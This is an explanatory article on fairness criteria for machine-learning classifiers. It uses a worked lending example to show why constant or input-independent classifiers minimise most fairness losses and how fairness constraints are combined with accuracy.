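# Why constant classifiers minimise fairness losses, and how fairness is combined with accuracy

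## What does it mean to train a classifier to be fair?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a case to a category based on a description of it. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to approve, and employers use them to sort job applicants. A classifier is fair if its decisions satisfy a stated criterion of equal treatment, usually a comparison between groups, such as men and women, or between similar individuals. Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria. Training a classifier to be fair means building one of them into the procedure that produces the rule. Most of the criteria compare how people are treated without regard to whether the decisions are good, so developers normally combine them with a measure of accuracy.

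Lending is the usual example. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance. They point out that American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate in credit for nearly 50 years, and have used algorithms to make credit decisions for most of that time.

### Scores, thresholds and losses

Most classifiers work in two stages. A model turns an applicant's features, such as income and credit history, into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The lender then picks a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it.

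The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the standard result that a threshold of 1/2 produces the fewest errors if the score is the true probability and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In its credit example, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. The lender then breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 6/7, or about 86%, so the threshold should be set there.

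The model learns to produce scores from past cases with known outcomes. Training requires a task loss, a number that grows with the model's prediction errors. The simplest is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. Squared error is calculated from the score itself. If an applicant repaid, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a score of 0.3 gives 0.49. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the same two scores give 0.22 and 1.20. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more than squared error does, since a score of 0.01 for this applicant gives a log loss of 4.6 but a squared error of only 0.98.

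Training means searching for the model with the lowest average loss on the past cases. Usually, an algorithm starts from arbitrary parameters, computes the loss, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the loss is an average, a model with a low task loss may still make most of its mistakes on one small group, and the procedure does not correct for this unless the developer adds something that does.

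### A loan example

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan. In group B, 30 would. The share of a group whose true label is positive is its base rate, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. The lender trains a model, sets a threshold and gets this result:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
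| Would repay (base rate) | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Accepted, would repay | 48 | 18 |
| Accepted, would default | 10 | 7 |
| Acceptance rate | 58% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |

The acceptance rate is the share of a whole group that gets a loan. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan (48 of 60 in group A, 18 of 30 in group B), and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get one (10 of 40 in group A, 7 of 70 in group B). The lender makes 41 mistakes on 200 people, an error rate of 20.5%.

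"Positive" means "repays" throughout. Models that predict default often label default as the positive case, which swaps the meanings of the two error rates. *Classification* warns that this regularly causes confusion.

The example treats these percentages as exact, but a real audit could not. Group B has only 30 repayers, so accepting one more of them raises its true positive rate by more than three percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard fairness measures often flag what is essentially noise in small groups as a violation, and that fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in large groups.

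### The criteria and their losses

Demographic parity holds when every group is accepted at the same rate:

P(accept | group A) = P(accept | group B)

Here P(accept | group A) stands for the probability that a member of group A gets a loan. To turn the criterion into a fairness loss, a number that is zero when the criterion holds and grows as the classifier violates it, one takes the gap between the two sides:

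Demographic parity loss = |P(accept | group A) − P(accept | group B)|

For the lender above, the loss is 0.58 − 0.25 = 0.33. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes demographic parity as similar to, but stricter than, the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's acceptance rate is only 43% of group A's.

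In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues argued that demographic parity was inadequate and proposed individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, although criteria similar to both had appeared in research on educational testing decades earlier.

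The loan example illustrates their complaints about demographic parity. A lender could accept 30 carefully chosen repayers from group A and 30 people chosen at random from group B, of whom about 9 would repay. The acceptance rates match, so the fairness loss is zero, yet a creditworthy applicant has a 50% chance of a loan in group A and a 30% chance in group B. The group B borrowers will also default far more often, which leaves their group with a bad record. But a lender who could predict repayment perfectly and accepted exactly the 90 people who would repay would accept 60% of group A and 30% of group B, for a fairness loss of 0.30. Hardt and colleagues thought it hard to call such a lender discriminatory.

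Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay, who should have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(accept | repays, group A) = P(accept | repays, group B)

These are the true positive rates, so the fairness loss is the gap between them:

Equal opportunity loss = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

P(accept | true label, group A) = P(accept | true label, group B), for both values of the true label

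Its loss can be the sum of the two gaps:

Equalized odds loss = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35

Some developers use the larger gap instead of the sum. Either version is zero only when both rates match across groups. The clairvoyant lender scores zero on both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

Critics of these two criteria point out that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates in different groups, so equalizing the rates means predicting less accurately for some group than the lender could have. Both criteria also use the true label as the measure of who deserves a loan. If the records reflect past injustice, equalizing error rates against them does little good, though any model trained on those records has the same problem.

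In the loan example, a lender cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds unless its decisions are unrelated to repayment. A group's acceptance rate is its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the share who would default. If both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the lender accepts 0.6t + 0.4f of group A and 0.3t + 0.7f of group B. These are equal only if t = f, which means someone who would repay has no better chance of a loan than someone who would default. *Classification* proves that for any two-valued label, when base rates are unequal, both criteria can hold only if the score is unrelated to the outcome. A "fairness loss" is therefore always the loss for one chosen criterion, and a model that does well on it may do badly on another.

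According to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), work on credit scoring commonly sorts fairness measures into independence (acceptance rates), separation (error rates) and sufficiency. Sufficiency holds when people with the same score repay at the same rate, whatever their group. Ordinary training often achieves this approximately, so developers have less reason to write a loss for it.

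Individual fairness does away with groups. It needs a distance d(x, x′) between any two applicants x and x′, small when they are alike in the respects that matter for the loan. Dwork and colleagues let the classifier decide by chance, so that each applicant has some probability of acceptance, and they require similar people to have similar probabilities. With only two outcomes, the condition takes the simple form that *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) uses:

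|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair x, x′

where s(x) is the probability that applicant x gets the loan. Take two applicants at distance 0.1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.48. The difference is 0.07 and the condition holds. If the lender instead treats those numbers as scores and applies a threshold of 0.5, one applicant is certain to get the loan and the other is certain not to, a difference of 1 between two people who are nearly alike. A sharp threshold will break individual fairness wherever similar people fall on either side of it.

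Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, measure the violation on a pair as the amount by which the difference exceeds the distance, plus a small tolerance. Leaving out the tolerance and averaging over pairs gives a fairness loss:

Individual fairness loss = average over pairs of max(0, |s(x) − s(x′)| − d(x, x′))

The pair above contributes 0 when the lender uses probabilities and 0.9 when it uses the threshold.

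The weak point is the distance, which Dwork and colleagues suggested a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply. They conceded that justifying it was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Bechavod and colleagues call the lack of such measures a major obstacle to adoption. Their method needs no explicit distance and relies on an auditor who looks at the decisions and points out a pair of people who should have been treated more similarly.

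All the group losses depend on acceptance rates, which count decisions. A small change in a parameter usually leaves these rates the same, and they jump when someone's score crosses the threshold. Algorithms that follow small changes in the loss can't use such rates directly, so developers train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate, which often replaces each group's acceptance rate with its average score. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that outline objects in pictures. Its demographic parity penalty is the gap between groups in the average probability that the model assigns to the object.

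### Where fairness can enter

A developer can try to make a classifier fairer by changing the data (pre-processing), the training (in-processing) or the outputs of the finished model (post-processing). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 123 use pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with 70 covering more than one.

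Methods that change the data aim to remove the link between group and outcome before any model is trained. The developer may give some past cases more weight or resample them. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes another option, which is to learn a new representation of the applicants that obscures their group and keeps the useful information. An older technique called "massaging" changes the recorded outcomes of some past applicants close to the decision boundary. If a representation contains no trace of group membership, any ordinary model trained on it will satisfy demographic parity, whatever it predicts. In practice the cleaning is imperfect, and Agarwal and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data treated in this way were still substantially unfair.

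Intervening during training means changing what the algorithm minimises. The developer can set a limit on the fairness loss and look for the most accurate model within it, or add the fairness loss to the task loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × fairness loss

The fairness weight λ (lambda) sets how much a unit of unfairness counts relative to a unit of prediction error, and λ = 0 is ordinary training. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) combines the two this way, with a fairness loss that compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. Because the fairness criterion is part of training, this approach can give the best accuracy for a given level of fairness. However, it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and a method written for one type of model may not work for another.

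Adjusting a finished model requires neither. Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping an organisation's existing score and choosing the decision rule separately for each group. The lender in the example could lower the threshold for group B until it accepted 24 of the group's 30 repayers, which matches group A's 80% and brings the equal opportunity loss to zero. It would probably accept more defaulters as well, perhaps 14 instead of 7. The common objection is that applicants with identical scores then get different decisions because of their group. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group when deciding. This fits poorly with US lending practice, where, as Black and colleagues report, firms check that none of a model's inputs is a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy for one.

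In all three places, something other than the fairness loss has to keep the classifier useful, because none of the fairness losses defined above rewards lending to people who will repay. Even equalized odds uses the true label only to sort applicants before comparing their rates. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer therefore scores zero on a fairness loss. What would training produce if the lender dropped the task loss and trained on a fairness loss alone?

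## Why does a classifier that ignores its input get a perfect fairness score?

A lender that trained a model on a fairness loss alone could end up with one that accepts every applicant, rejects every applicant or grants loans by lottery. All three rules reduce the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds losses to zero, and they also satisfy individual fairness. They are input-independent classifiers, meaning that each applicant's chance of a loan is the same whatever the application contains, even though a lottery gives applicants different outcomes. Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are constant classifiers, the extreme cases in which that chance is 1 or 0 and every applicant gets the same answer.

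### Group criteria

Let q be the probability that an input-independent classifier accepts an applicant. Now take any set of people whose membership does not depend on the decision, such as group A, or the members of group A who would repay. Everyone in the set has the same chance q, so the set's acceptance rate is an average of identical numbers:

P(accept | set) = q

The demographic parity and equal opportunity losses are each a gap between two such rates, so both equal |q − q| = 0. The equalized odds loss is the sum of two such gaps, so it is also zero. Smooth surrogates give the same result. For example, if a model gives everyone a score of 0.4, the average score is 0.4 in both groups.

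A lottery has zero fairness loss when the loss is computed from each group's probability of acceptance, but the acceptance rates in a single draw can still differ by chance. With 100 applicants per group and a 50% chance of a loan, they would differ by about six percentage points on average.

When Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, they noted in passing that it is always easy to construct a "trivial predictor" that satisfies the criterion, such as one that always answers 0 or always answers 1. They wanted a good predictor, so they used a task loss to define "good".

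Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, give a more general definition that allows any number of possible answers and any number of groups, which may overlap and may depend on the true label. A classifier passes if the frequency of each answer differs between the compared groups by no more than a chosen tolerance. Any constant classifier passes, even with a tolerance of zero.

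A constant classifier still gets a perfect score when more groups are checked. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts all black men, all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes, yet it rejects every black woman. The paper proposes comparing a very large, possibly infinite, collection of subgroups at once. This detects the gerrymandered classifier, but a classifier that accepts everyone still passes because it accepts 100% of every subgroup.

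Combining fairness criteria does not exclude constant classifiers either. When base rates differ between groups, constant classifiers satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, but no useful classifier does.

Researchers also use the constant classifier to guarantee that fairness constraints can be met. Kearns and colleagues search for the most accurate classifier that meets all their subgroup constraints. They assume that the candidate models include a constant classifier, so at least one candidate meets the constraints on any data. This assumption is mild, because a logistic regression or a neural network gives everyone the same score if all the weights on its inputs are zero. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) uses the same argument to prove that some classifier always meets the paper's fairness criterion, and notes that almost all practical models can represent a constant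 function.

### Individual fairness and penalties on pairs

Individual fairness requires |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of applicants. If everyone has the same probability q of getting a loan, the left side is |q − q| = 0. A distance is never negative, so the condition holds for every pair whatever distances a regulator chooses, even if it declares all applicants identical and sets every distance to zero. The criterion limits how differently a lender may treat two applicants but never requires a difference, so the lender may treat a very strong applicant and a very weak one alike.

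Dwork and colleagues called a classifier that satisfies their fairness criterion "Lipschitz", a mathematical term for a function whose output changes no faster than its input. Immediately after defining the criterion, they remarked that "there always exists a Lipschitz classifier", since it is enough to give every person the same probabilities. They concluded that the choice between fair classifiers has to depend on some notion of utility. Rothblum and Yona wrote in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that "fairness, on its own, can always be obtained by outputting a constant predictor". In their view, the task is interesting because it combines fairness with accuracy.

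The same thing happens when the model predicts a number instead of making a decision. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, defined a family of fairness losses for this case, which they called penalties. The individual version considers every pair made up of one person from each group:

Individual penalty = average over cross-group pairs of weight(y, y′) × (prediction − prediction′)²

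Here y and y′ are the two people's true outcomes, and the weight is larger when the outcomes are closer. For numerical outcomes, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the weight was e^(−(y − y′)²), which is 1 when the outcomes are equal and 0.37 when they are one standard deviation apart. The group version averages the weighted differences before squaring, so a difference favouring group A in one pair can cancel a difference favouring group B in another. In a hybrid version, for outcomes with two values, differences can cancel only among people with the same outcome.

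A constant prediction makes every difference zero, so all three penalties are zero. A model that is always right can still be penalised. If two people's outcomes are one standard deviation apart, its predictions for them are too, and the pair contributes 0.37 × 1² = 0.37 to the average, which makes the model less fair by this measure than one that predicts the same number for everyone.

Berk and colleagues consider a related objection that their penalties might just be an unusual stand-in for accuracy, because they are small for a perfect model. They answer that perfect models almost never exist, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalties are lower for the one that treats groups more similarly. They also state that any constant model exactly minimises all the penalties. As they raised the fairness weight in their experiments, the models moved towards a constant, "perfectly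 fair but trivial" solution.

With the exponential weights, only a constant model brings the individual penalty to zero on the training data. Every pair has a positive weight, so the penalty is zero only if each person in group A has the same prediction as each person in group B, which means everyone has the same prediction. For binary outcomes, Berk and colleagues instead gave weight only to pairs with matching outcomes. A model can then reach zero by predicting one number for all the positives and another for all the negatives, so both a perfect model and a constant one have zero penalty.

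### The loan example

If the lender accepts all 200 applicants, it is right about the 90 who would repay, an accuracy of 45%. If it rejects them all, it is right about the 110 who would default, an accuracy of 55%. A lottery that gives each applicant a loan with probability q has an expected accuracy of 0.45q + 0.55(1 − q), which lies between those two figures.

The lender's original model was right 79.5% of the time, but it violates all three group criteria, so it is less fair than a lottery on any of these measures. "Accept all" would make 110 bad loans and "reject all" would end the business, but fairness losses don't include either outcome. They also don't determine whether turning everyone away is itself unfair.

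### Criteria that an input-independent classifier can fail

The proof for group criteria works because those criteria compare how often the classifier gives a certain answer in different sets of people, and the sets do not depend on the classifier's answer. Some other well-known criteria do not have this form, and a constant classifier can violate them when base rates differ.

One of these is equal overall accuracy, which requires the classifier to be right equally often in each group. "Accept all" is right about 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and "reject all" is right about 40% and 70%. The criterion compares the share of correct answers, and whether an answer is correct depends on the true label, so base rates matter. For a lottery with probability q, accuracy in a group with base rate p is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting one group from the other gives:

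Accuracy gap = |(0.6 − 0.3) × (2q − 1)|

This is zero only when q = 1/2. Predicting by a fair coin flip is right half the time in both groups, so it gets a perfect score, although neither constant classifier does.

A fairness criterion can hold for a constant classifier but fail for a random one, even though both ignore their input. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) defines "treatment equality" as an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. In the loan example, false negatives are repayers who get no loan and false positives are defaulters who get one. "Accept all" has no false negatives, so the ratio is 0 in both groups and the criterion holds. Deciding by a fair coin flip would produce 30 false negatives and 20 false positives in group A, a ratio of 1.5, and 15 false negatives and 35 false positives in group B, a ratio of 0.43.

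Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in each group. A rule that ignores its input accepts either a whole group or a random sample of it, so the repayment rate among accepted applicants is the group's base rate, which is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. No value of q makes these rates equal. If the lender rejects everyone, precision is undefined because there are no accepted applicants. Xian and Zhao, and Agarwal and colleagues, both note that predictive parity falls outside their general definitions of group fairness because it conditions on the classifier's output.

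*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* uses a hypothetical parole tool to show how much depends on base rates. The tool predicts that all of 500 men and 50 women will fail on parole, and 80% of each group do. Its predictions are therefore right for 80% of the men and 80% of the women, and the two groups also have the same error rates and the same share predicted to fail. If 100 more men are added and all of them fail, the men's failure rate rises to 83%, and the same predictions are right more often for men than for women. The paper says this kind of result would probably lead to charges of gender bias, even though the tool makes the same prediction for everyone.

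Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of decisions. It requires that, among the people in each group who have score v, a share v turn out to be positive (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*). If 100 members of group B have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them should repay. When base rates are equal, the lender can satisfy this by giving everyone the common base rate as a score, which the paper calls "not a particularly informative risk assignment". In the loan example, the base rates differ, so no single score works. A score of 0.45 is right for the 200 applicants as a whole but too low for group A and too high for group B.

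The lender can still satisfy calibration without learning anything about individual applicants. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that the only constant score that is calibrated for a group is the group's base rate. If everyone in a group has score c, calibration requires a share c of them to be positive, and the share who are positive is the base rate, so c must equal the base rate. The lender therefore gives everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. These scores are perfectly calibrated but contain no information beyond group membership. According to Pleiss and colleagues, no other calibrated score for the group has higher error rates.

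This rule uses one fact about the applicant, so it does not ignore its input, and it does badly on the other criteria. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would accept all of group A and none of group B. Accuracy would be 65%, higher than that of any constant classifier, but the demographic parity loss would be 1, the maximum.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that calibration within groups conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores, which requires the average score of repayers to be the same in both groups, and likewise for defaulters. No score, not even a constant one, can satisfy both conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

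*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) gives up equality as the target and instead minimises the error rate of whichever group has the highest one. The lender's original model has a worst-group error rate of 22%, in group A. "Accept all" misclassifies 70% of group B, "reject all" misclassifies 60% of group A, and no lottery gets the worst-group error below 50%. An input-independent rule could be the best available if nothing in the applications helped to predict repayment. Otherwise the lender can do better by using the data, because worst-group error is a task loss measured on a single group. The paper also notes that if some model has the same error rate in every group, the minimax solution does at least as well for each of them. For example, a fair coin gives both groups an error rate of 50%, and the lender's original model is far better for both.

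The table applies each criterion to the loan example. In cells with two figures, the first is for group A and the second for group B.

| Criterion | Accept all | Reject all | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (acceptance rates) | Holds: 100%, 100% | Holds: 0%, 0% | Holds: 50%, 50% |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | Holds: 100%, 100% | Holds: 0%, 0% | Holds: 50%, 50% |
| Equalized odds (true and false positive rates) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
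| Demographic parity for every subgroup | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Individual fairness | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Equal overall accuracy | Fails: 60%, 30% | Fails: 40%, 70% | Holds: 50%, 50% |
| Treatment equality (false negatives ÷ false positives) | Holds: 0, 0 | Undefined | Fails: 1.5, 0.43 |
| Equal precision | Fails: 60%, 30% | Undefined | Fails: 60%, 30% |
| Calibration within groups (scores of 1, 0 and 0.5) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
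| Lowest worst-group error (original model: 22%) | Fails: 70% | Fails: 60% | Fails: 50% |

### Many solutions with the same loss

Input-independent classifiers are often not the only ones with a perfect score. The equalized odds loss is zero whenever the true positive rate is the same in both groups and the false positive rate is too, however good or bad those rates are. All seven rules below satisfy it in the loan example:

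| Rule | True positive rate, both groups | False positive rate, both groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the people who would repay | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A good but imperfect model | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Reject all | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accept all | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| A model that is usually wrong | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Accept exactly the people who would default | 0% | 100% | 0% |

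Minimising the equalized odds loss does not favour the top of this table over the bottom. Demographic parity is less favourable to good models, because the perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ between groups.

When several models have zero fairness loss, the one that training finds depends on where it starts, because training stops changing the model once the loss reaches zero. A new neural network typically has small random weights and gives everyone nearly the same score, so its fairness loss is already close to zero and training on that loss alone changes little. If all the scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the lender accepts everyone or no one. If training starts from the lender's existing model, it may stop at a nearby model that has equal rates and is still reasonably accurate.

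Berk and colleagues' individual penalty shows this dependence. A linear model adds a constant, the intercept, to a weighted sum of the features. Every term in the penalty is a difference between two predictions, so the intercept cancels out and doesn't affect the penalty. If a developer trained such a model on the penalty alone, with the exponential weights and no redundant features, the algorithm would shrink the weights on the features to zero and leave the intercept at its starting value. The model would then predict that value for everyone.

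Models that learn to represent images without labels have a similar problem. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. It proves that such a model can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every item the same representation, since a constant is easy to predict. A small training loss is therefore no evidence that the representation is useful. A common remedy, "stop-gradient", treats the target of each prediction as fixed when computing each update. This doesn't change the value of the loss, but it changes how the model is updated and can move a model that does not start out constant away from the constant solution.

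Developers of fair classifiers usually change the objective instead. Adding the error rate to it breaks the tie between the seven rules above, because no two are equally accurate.

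## What is the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness constraint, and can it be a constant?

The simplest way to bring accuracy back is to turn the fairness loss into a limit. The developer discards every classifier that exceeds the limit and picks the one with the lowest task loss from those that remain:

minimise task loss(f), subject to fairness loss(f) ≤ δ

Here f is the classifier and δ (delta) is the largest violation the developer will tolerate, which may be zero. Under the main fairness criteria, constant classifiers meet this limit for any δ, so the most accurate classifier that meets it is at least as accurate as the better of "accept all" and "reject all". It is usually much more accurate, but on some data no classifier that meets the limit is more accurate than a constant.

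### A linear program for individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues set up individual fairness as a problem of this kind. For each applicant x, the unknown is s(x), the probability of getting a loan. A loss function L gives the cost of accepting or rejecting each applicant, and the lender can choose it freely. The lender then has to:

minimise the average over applicants of s(x) × L(x, accept) + (1 − s(x)) × L(x, reject)

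subject to |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair, and 0 ≤ s(x) ≤ 1 for every applicant

Each condition on a pair is two inequalities, one for each direction of the difference. The objective and the inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. With 200 applicants, there are 200 unknowns and 19,900 pairs, which give 39,800 inequalities.

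Suppose a lender has two applicants, whose chances of repaying are 80% and 40%, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Without a constraint, it accepts the first and rejects the second, and expects 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 mistakes. If a regulator sets the distance between them at 0.3, the lender does best to accept the first for certain and the second with probability 0.7, and expects 0.74 mistakes. If the distance is zero, both must have the same probability of acceptance, and the lender does best to accept both, with 0.8 expected mistakes. The solution is now a constant classifier, but minimising the task loss still rules out worse constants, such as rejecting both, which would lead to 1.2 expected mistakes.

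Dwork and colleagues also considered a version that compares ratios, in which an outcome's probability for one applicant may be at most e^d times its probability for another, where d is the distance between them. This version suits distances that have no upper limit. But if one applicant is certain to get a loan, everyone else must be too, because that applicant's probability of rejection is zero and e^d × 0 is zero. A classifier that gives anyone a definite answer must therefore be constant.

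The program assigns probabilities only to the people listed in it, so it does not give the lender a rule for next month's applicants. Dwork and colleagues noted that extending the solution to a wider population was an additional challenge.

### Adjusting a finished classifier

To satisfy equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues adjust an existing classifier using only its decision and the applicant's group. For each of the two groups, the lender chooses the probability of accepting an applicant the classifier accepted and the probability of accepting one it rejected, which makes four numbers in total.

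The options are easiest to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The classifier's performance in one group is a point on this graph. "Reject all" is the point (0, 0), "accept all" is (1, 1), and lotteries lie on the diagonal between them. Reversing all the classifier's decisions gives a fourth point. By mixing these four rules at random, the lender can reach any point in the quadrilateral with these corners, but no point outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender must choose a point where the two groups' quadrilaterals overlap. The expected task loss is linear in the four probabilities, so minimising it is also a linear program.

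Suppose the lender from the earlier example tries a different model on the same 200 applicants, of whom 60% would repay in group A and 30% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 67% |

Overall accuracy is 73.5%. The model does better in group A on both rates, so group B's quadrilateral lies entirely inside group A's. The lender can make its decisions in group A as poor as those in group B, but it cannot do the opposite. The best shared point turns out to be the one where group B already is. The lender leaves group B's decisions alone. In group A it accepts, by lottery, 70% of the people the model accepted and 20% of the people the model rejected:

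True positive rate in A = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

False positive rate in A = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.30

In group A, 36 of the 60 repayers now get a loan, down from 48, and 12 defaulters get one, up from 8. Group A's accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, and overall accuracy falls from 73.5% to 65.5%. A common objection to this method is that the whole drop in accuracy falls on group A and nobody in group B gains. The resulting classifier is still much more accurate than the best constant classifier, "reject all", which is right 55% of the time.

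The loss can be less one-sided. Suppose the lender's original model had true and false positive rates of 80% and 25% in group A and 60% and 10% in group B, so neither group did better on both. The best point the groups can share is a true positive rate of 64.5% and a false positive rate of 20.2%. To reach it, the lender turns down about 19% of the group A applicants the model accepted and accepts about 11% of the group B applicants it rejected. Accuracy falls in both groups, and from 79.5% to 72.9% overall, but group B applicants who would repay are more likely to get a loan than before.

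### Why equalized odds needs lotteries

A lender may not want to decide loans by lottery. In the example where the model does better in group A, that leaves four rules for each group: follow the model, reverse it, accept everyone or reject everyone. There are 16 ways to pair a rule for group A with a rule for group B. Only accepting everyone in both groups or rejecting everyone in both gives the groups the same true and false positive rates. Without lotteries, the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds is therefore a constant, and accuracy drops from 65.5% to 55%.

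A score gives the lender more options than a yes-or-no decision, because each threshold produces a different pair of rates. Plotting these pairs for one group gives the ROC curve, which runs from "reject all" to "accept all". If the two groups' curves cross, the lender can use each group's threshold at that point. But Hardt and colleagues pointed out that the curves may meet only at their endpoints, which are the constant classifiers, or cross at a point with poor accuracy.

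Hardt and colleagues solved this by using two thresholds in a group. The lender rejects everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone above the upper one and holds a lottery for those in between. The lender can then reach the points between the group's curve and the diagonal, so the best rates it can achieve in both groups lie on whichever curve is lower. Accuracy therefore depends on the group for which the score works worst, which they saw as an incentive to collect better data on that group. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, so if scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

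*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) studies when a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds. Apart from constants, such a classifier can do so only if it accepts exactly the same share of repayers in every group, and the same share of defaulters in every group. Tang and Zhang call this condition restrictive, because a rule chosen for accuracy would meet it only by coincidence. They also prove that if the original classifier is informative, some randomized classifier always satisfies equalized odds while accepting repayers more often than defaulters. A lender could replace the explicit lottery with an irrelevant detail, such as the last digit of the application number, but the decision would still be effectively random. Tang and Zhang worry about using chance in high-stakes decisions, where equal rates between groups do little for a person who is rejected at random.

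They also show that adjusting yes-or-no decisions is never better than training with the constraint from the start, and is generally worse, because the adjustment ignores everything else in the application. Starting from a score avoids much of this problem. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given the whole application and the applicant's group, adjusting it produces the most accurate equalized-odds classifier. They also bound the extra loss from using an imperfect score. If its true and false positive rates are within 0.01 of the ideal score's at every threshold and in each group, the adjusted classifier's expected loss is at most about 0.028 above the optimum.

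*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the geometric method to several criteria at once, including equal precision. They first find the best pair of rates for each group within the area that group's curve allows, then choose lotteries that reach those rates while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. The criteria usually cannot all hold exactly, so the method allows a tolerance for each. It also keeps the acceptance rate above a small positive number. This excludes "reject all", for which precision is undefined.

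### Thresholds that depend on the group or the person

A fairness constraint moves the threshold of 1/2 that minimises errors when scores are true probabilities. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out how for demographic parity and equal opportunity. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, where group A has the higher acceptance rate, the lender should accept applicant x if:

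P(repays | x) > c + λ × (P(group A | x) − 1/2)

Here c is the ordinary threshold and λ is the fairness weight. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, an applicant who certainly belongs to group A needs a 60% chance of repaying, one who certainly belongs to group B needs 40%, and one whose application gives no clue about group needs 50%. For equal opportunity, the formula multiplies the chance of repaying by a correction instead of adding a correction to the threshold.

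Menon and Williamson suggest training two ordinary models, one to predict repayment and one to predict group, and combining them with the formula. The lender can then change λ without retraining either model.

If the lender knows each applicant's group, there is a single threshold for each group. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived explicit thresholds for any tolerance δ. In the form given by Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, they are:

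| Criterion | Threshold in group A | Threshold in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + λ/(2p_A) | 1/2 − λ/(2p_B) |
| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − λ/r_A) | 1/(2 + λ/r_B) |

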